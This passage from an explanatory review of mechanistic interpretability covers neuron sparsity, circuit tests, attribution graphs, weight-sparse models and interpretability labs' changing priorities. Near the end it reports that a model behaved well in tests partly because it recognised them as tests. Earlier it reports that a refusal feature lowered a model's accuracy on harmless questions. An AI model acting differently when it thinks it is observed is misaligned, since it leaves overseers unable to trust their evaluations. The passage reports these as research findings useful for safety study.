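A neuron can also look polysemantic from its inputs but simple from its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automatic description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

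In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The 2020 complaint was about a neuron that responds to a cat in one picture and a car in another, and this measure would count such a neuron only if it contributed both meanings on the same occasion. The result shows that a neuron's contribution is usually clear in context, but the neuron may still have different meanings in different contexts.

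*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Single neurons are therefore informative enough to be useful.

### How many neurons does a model use at once?

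Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai found the fewest neurons it could keep per token without raising the error by more than the same 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed rose sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite, but it rose in all four families of standard models.

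The percentage for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai had not checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model and did not assume that it was.

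None of this contradicts the estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. All 286,000 neurons could be readable, but a complete explanation of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would then have 286,000 parts, not counting the connections between them.

### Why readable neurons do not yet make readable circuits

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly objected to what people concluded from it. *Media Monitor* reports three responses from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed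 the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

The tests that Tigges and colleagues published in November somewhat weaken Potts's complaint. Hilton's still holds, and it is compatible with the 90 per cent estimate, which is about single neurons, not how they work together. Cammarata agrees that the news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

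There is also reason to expect trouble with the connections in particular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer compresses features in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more because every layer passes its results through it. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. This is a prediction, not a measurement. If it is right, both the toy model and the recent audits could be correct, because they would apply to different parts of the network.

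Readable neurons would then still communicate through a stream that carries more features than it has dimensions. Suppose one neuron writes to the stream in one of the three directions from the earlier example, and a later neuron reads from another. The dot product of these directions is −0.5, only because three directions share two dimensions, so the neurons appear to have a substantial negative connection. That connection has no effect if their features never occur in the same text.

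Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Anthropic's researchers had found that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together. They suspected interference but had no further evidence, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure how much each weight affected the output and whether it helped or harmed the model's predictions.

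If interference weights are common in large models, a person cannot read a circuit from the weights alone, even with a correct label on every neuron. They also need to know which neurons are active together, and that depends on the text they test. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares the Goodfire results with the field's original aim, which was partly to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations. A connection that goes unused in millions of ordinary tokens could still matter in such a situation.

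Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting from one behaviour and looking only for the neurons that cause it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and find that the resulting circuits are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

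## Whether circuits explain whole behaviours of language models

Researchers often study how a language model chooses between two names. If the model reads "Ann and Tom met, and Ann gave a book to", it should continue with "Tom". To find the parts responsible, researchers run the model on many such sentences and on altered copies with a different answer. They then score each part by how much it contributes to the difference between the model's outputs, and the highest-scoring parts form the candidate circuit.

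A candidate can pass or fail four tests:

- *Necessity:* removing the circuit breaks the behaviour.
- *Sufficiency:* the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour when researchers switch off everything else.
- *Consistency:* the model relies on mostly the same parts for different examples of the task.
- *Specificity:* removing the circuit harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

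Any network gets worse if it loses enough parts, so a fair test of necessity compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of parts of the same size. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, 60 per cent after losing the random parts and 15 per cent after losing the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (60 − 15) / 90 = 0.5.

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers often measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. If this preference is 4 in the full model, 3 when only the circuit works normally and −1 when no part does, the circuit recovers (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 80% of the behaviour.

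Researchers may still be unable to explain a circuit that passes these tests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that removing parts of a system can also mislead, because the rest may compensate. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, its singing suffers at once, but finches with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Later components of a language model can likewise partly compensate for a removed attention head, so ablation may understate how much the head normally does.

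An early test of the approach on a large model had mixed results. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Existing tools worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks involved in the choice. They found that some of the heads partly track an answer's place in the list, such as "second item", but this only partly explained what the heads did when the team replaced the labels A to D with random ones.

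### From activations to attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP blocks can each do many jobs, so researchers also build circuits from smaller units that a second network learns. The best-known network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which is trained on a large collection of activation vectors from one place in a model. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises approximation errors and, in the standard version, the sum of these weights.

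Suppose a layer of two neurons has the activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with weights that total 7, or 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a single weight of 5. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is lower for the single entry. Training does not require that entry to mean anything to a person, so researchers have to check afterwards whether it does.

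A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to imitate an MLP block, predicting the block's output from its input using only a few entries at a time. Each entry detects one pattern in the input and adds another to the residual stream, as an MLP neuron does.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. They held the attention patterns fixed for a single prompt, so that one feature's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a link weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the later feature's input. Keeping only the features and links that matter most to the output gives an attribution graph.

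The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features that make the model name a capital, producing "Austin". The graph also shows a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin.

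To test this account, the team suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features would not have produced the capital of California. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, at least on this prompt.

But the method often fails. The team reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. In *Circuit Tracing*, when the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks of a smaller model, the model predicted the same next token as before only about half the time. An attribution graph corrects for the difference by adding error terms that nobody can interpret. It also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended to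 one word rather than another.

Anthropic has since begun to study attention in the same way. In preliminary work from November 2025, its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. The model got all of them right, but only 48.1 per cent when an added sentence suggested that the user meant harm. The researchers traced the errors to a refusal feature that makes certain heads pay less attention to the correct answer. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

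Interventions like these matter because the usual scores for learned features can be misleading. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the models' activations about as accurately as they did for trained models, and automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well. Text has structure of its own, and some of it remains after a pass through random weights. A feature that responds to a recognisable kind of word may therefore not be part of anything the model has learned.

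### The same parts for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested the consistency and specificity of circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the two-names task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and easy and hard science exams. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from single MLP neurons.

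For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of parts selected on at least half of its prompts. Consistency was the average share of a prompt's selected parts that belonged to this circuit. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. If removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the specificity gap is 1 point.

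They did all this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate what would happen if a part behaved as it does on the altered prompt, but they use different rules to trace the answer back through the network.

| Parts | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
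| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and blocks are thus consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. Removing the circuit for addition harms performance on a science exam about as much as removing the exam's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but most of the neurons that score highly on one prompt don't score highly on most others.

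The make-up of the larger circuits helps to explain this. The smaller Gemma 2 model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so 10 per cent of its parts is about 23. Under EAP-IG, more than nine tenths of the parts in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks, so a typical circuit contained most of the model's MLP blocks, whatever the task. The model unsurprisingly fails without them, and that failure is little help in understanding how it adds numbers.

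Even a consistency of 3.9 per cent leaves about 900 recurring neurons, because these models have about 230,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons and a prompt's circuit contains at least 23,000 of them. For most tasks, removing the recurring neurons harmed performance on that task much more than on others. The circuits therefore share a task-specific core, but it is only a small part of what the scoring method selects on any one prompt. Neurons remained much less consistent than components at every circuit size, so selecting fewer of them did not solve the problem.

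Two tasks were exceptions, in opposite directions. The components found only in the addition circuit were specific to that task, since removing them eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the two-names task, removing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

The circuit found for a task also depends heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. Two ten-part circuits with four parts in common score 4 / 16 = 0.25. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. RelP's component circuits were slightly more specific to their task, but removing them did only a little more damage than removing random parts. Their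 average necessity was 0.11, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG. A published circuit may therefore reflect the method used to find it as much as the model.

Li and Subramani suggest three reasons why circuits for different tasks overlap. MLP blocks may do general work that every task needs, such as recalling facts or putting tokens into a useful form. One block may hold different features for different tasks, as it would under superposition. Or the model may reuse the same operations across many tasks, which could be why it generalises. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, while the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task.

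Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons did not remove the trade-off. In the one model where the researchers tested this, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The results also held when the researchers replaced a part's activity with its average instead of zero. However, the tasks all had short answers, and larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

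### One task, several mechanisms

The low consistency may come partly from assuming that a model uses one mechanism for each task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the standard procedure averages scores over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, even if the model handles different examples in different ways.

They demonstrated the problem with an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the arithmetic circuit recovered 0.92 of the model's behaviour on arithmetic but −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than having no circuit. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, and most of its connections also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore pass a sufficiency test on a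 whole dataset even when it consists of two mechanisms.

They then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. Only 43 of the 136 pairs had circuits that each worked on the other variant's examples. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. The one-way cases are ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other. But the differences could be large. In a Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first box in the list recovered 0.93 of the behaviour on those questions and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

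These results may be compatible with Li and Subramani's apparently conflicting finding that circuits for different tasks were nearly interchangeable. Rai and colleagues selected individual connections and tested whether they were sufficient, while Li and Subramani selected whole components and tested whether they were necessary. They could both be right if tasks use many of the same components but pass information between them differently. This would fit the original idea of a circuit, in which the connections matter as much as the components.

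Rai and colleagues propose sorting examples into groups with similar scores before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, not as proof that they do. This makes the explanation longer, because a task that once had one circuit may now have several.

### Smaller circuits, found or trained

Two lines of work suggest that more compact explanations are possible. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. For the earlier question about Dallas, they found that small groups of neurons carried out steps such as mapping a city to its state, and that altering these neurons' activations could change the answer. Their method needs no transcoder, so the intermediate step is not just a product of the dictionary a transcoder learns.

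These circuits are much smaller than the ones Li and Subramani tested, and the experiments test different things. A hundred neurons may be enough to steer a behaviour even if thousands of others contribute a little on each prompt. Whether those hundred neurons explain the behaviour depends on whether an explanation must cover everything that affects the output or only the main mechanism.

OpenAI instead trained models to have simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance on simple tasks in Python code. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

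One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it.

Sparse weights make a model less capable at a given size. Larger sparse models balanced capability and simplicity better, but the team could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published the following month, reported no sign that sparse models would become efficient enough to compete at the frontier.

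The OpenAI results show that a transformer can perform some behaviours through circuits that people can fully understand, but not that ordinary training produces such circuits. Linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones would test this more directly, and the team had some early success in doing so.

### Why two laboratories changed course

The same post announced that Google DeepMind's team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It would work on problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by whether they helped with concrete tasks. The team was disappointed with progress toward the earlier goal, including its own. It cited persistent errors in learned dictionaries and the way models compensate for ablations. It also found that most existing methods work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act in complex environments.

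The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still thought the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Meanwhile, partial understanding had proved useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

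Anthropic, which did much of the work on circuits, announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour.

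These decisions are weak evidence about the circuits hypothesis. A laboratory could believe that networks consist of readable circuits and still stop looking for them, if a full account would arrive too late or a partial one is enough. Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now, and they would apply even if the hypothesis were true. Google DeepMind's technical complaints are relevant to the hypothesis, but the evidence is the errors and the compensation, and adding the decision itself would count them twice. The team's disappointment is some evidence of how hard the work is, because its members had put years into it.

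One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic of the field, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Another objected that asking for a payoff within ten years steers people away from fundamental discoveries, whose uses are rarely clear in advance. Google DeepMind's team wrote that it could not rule out success with more time and investment.
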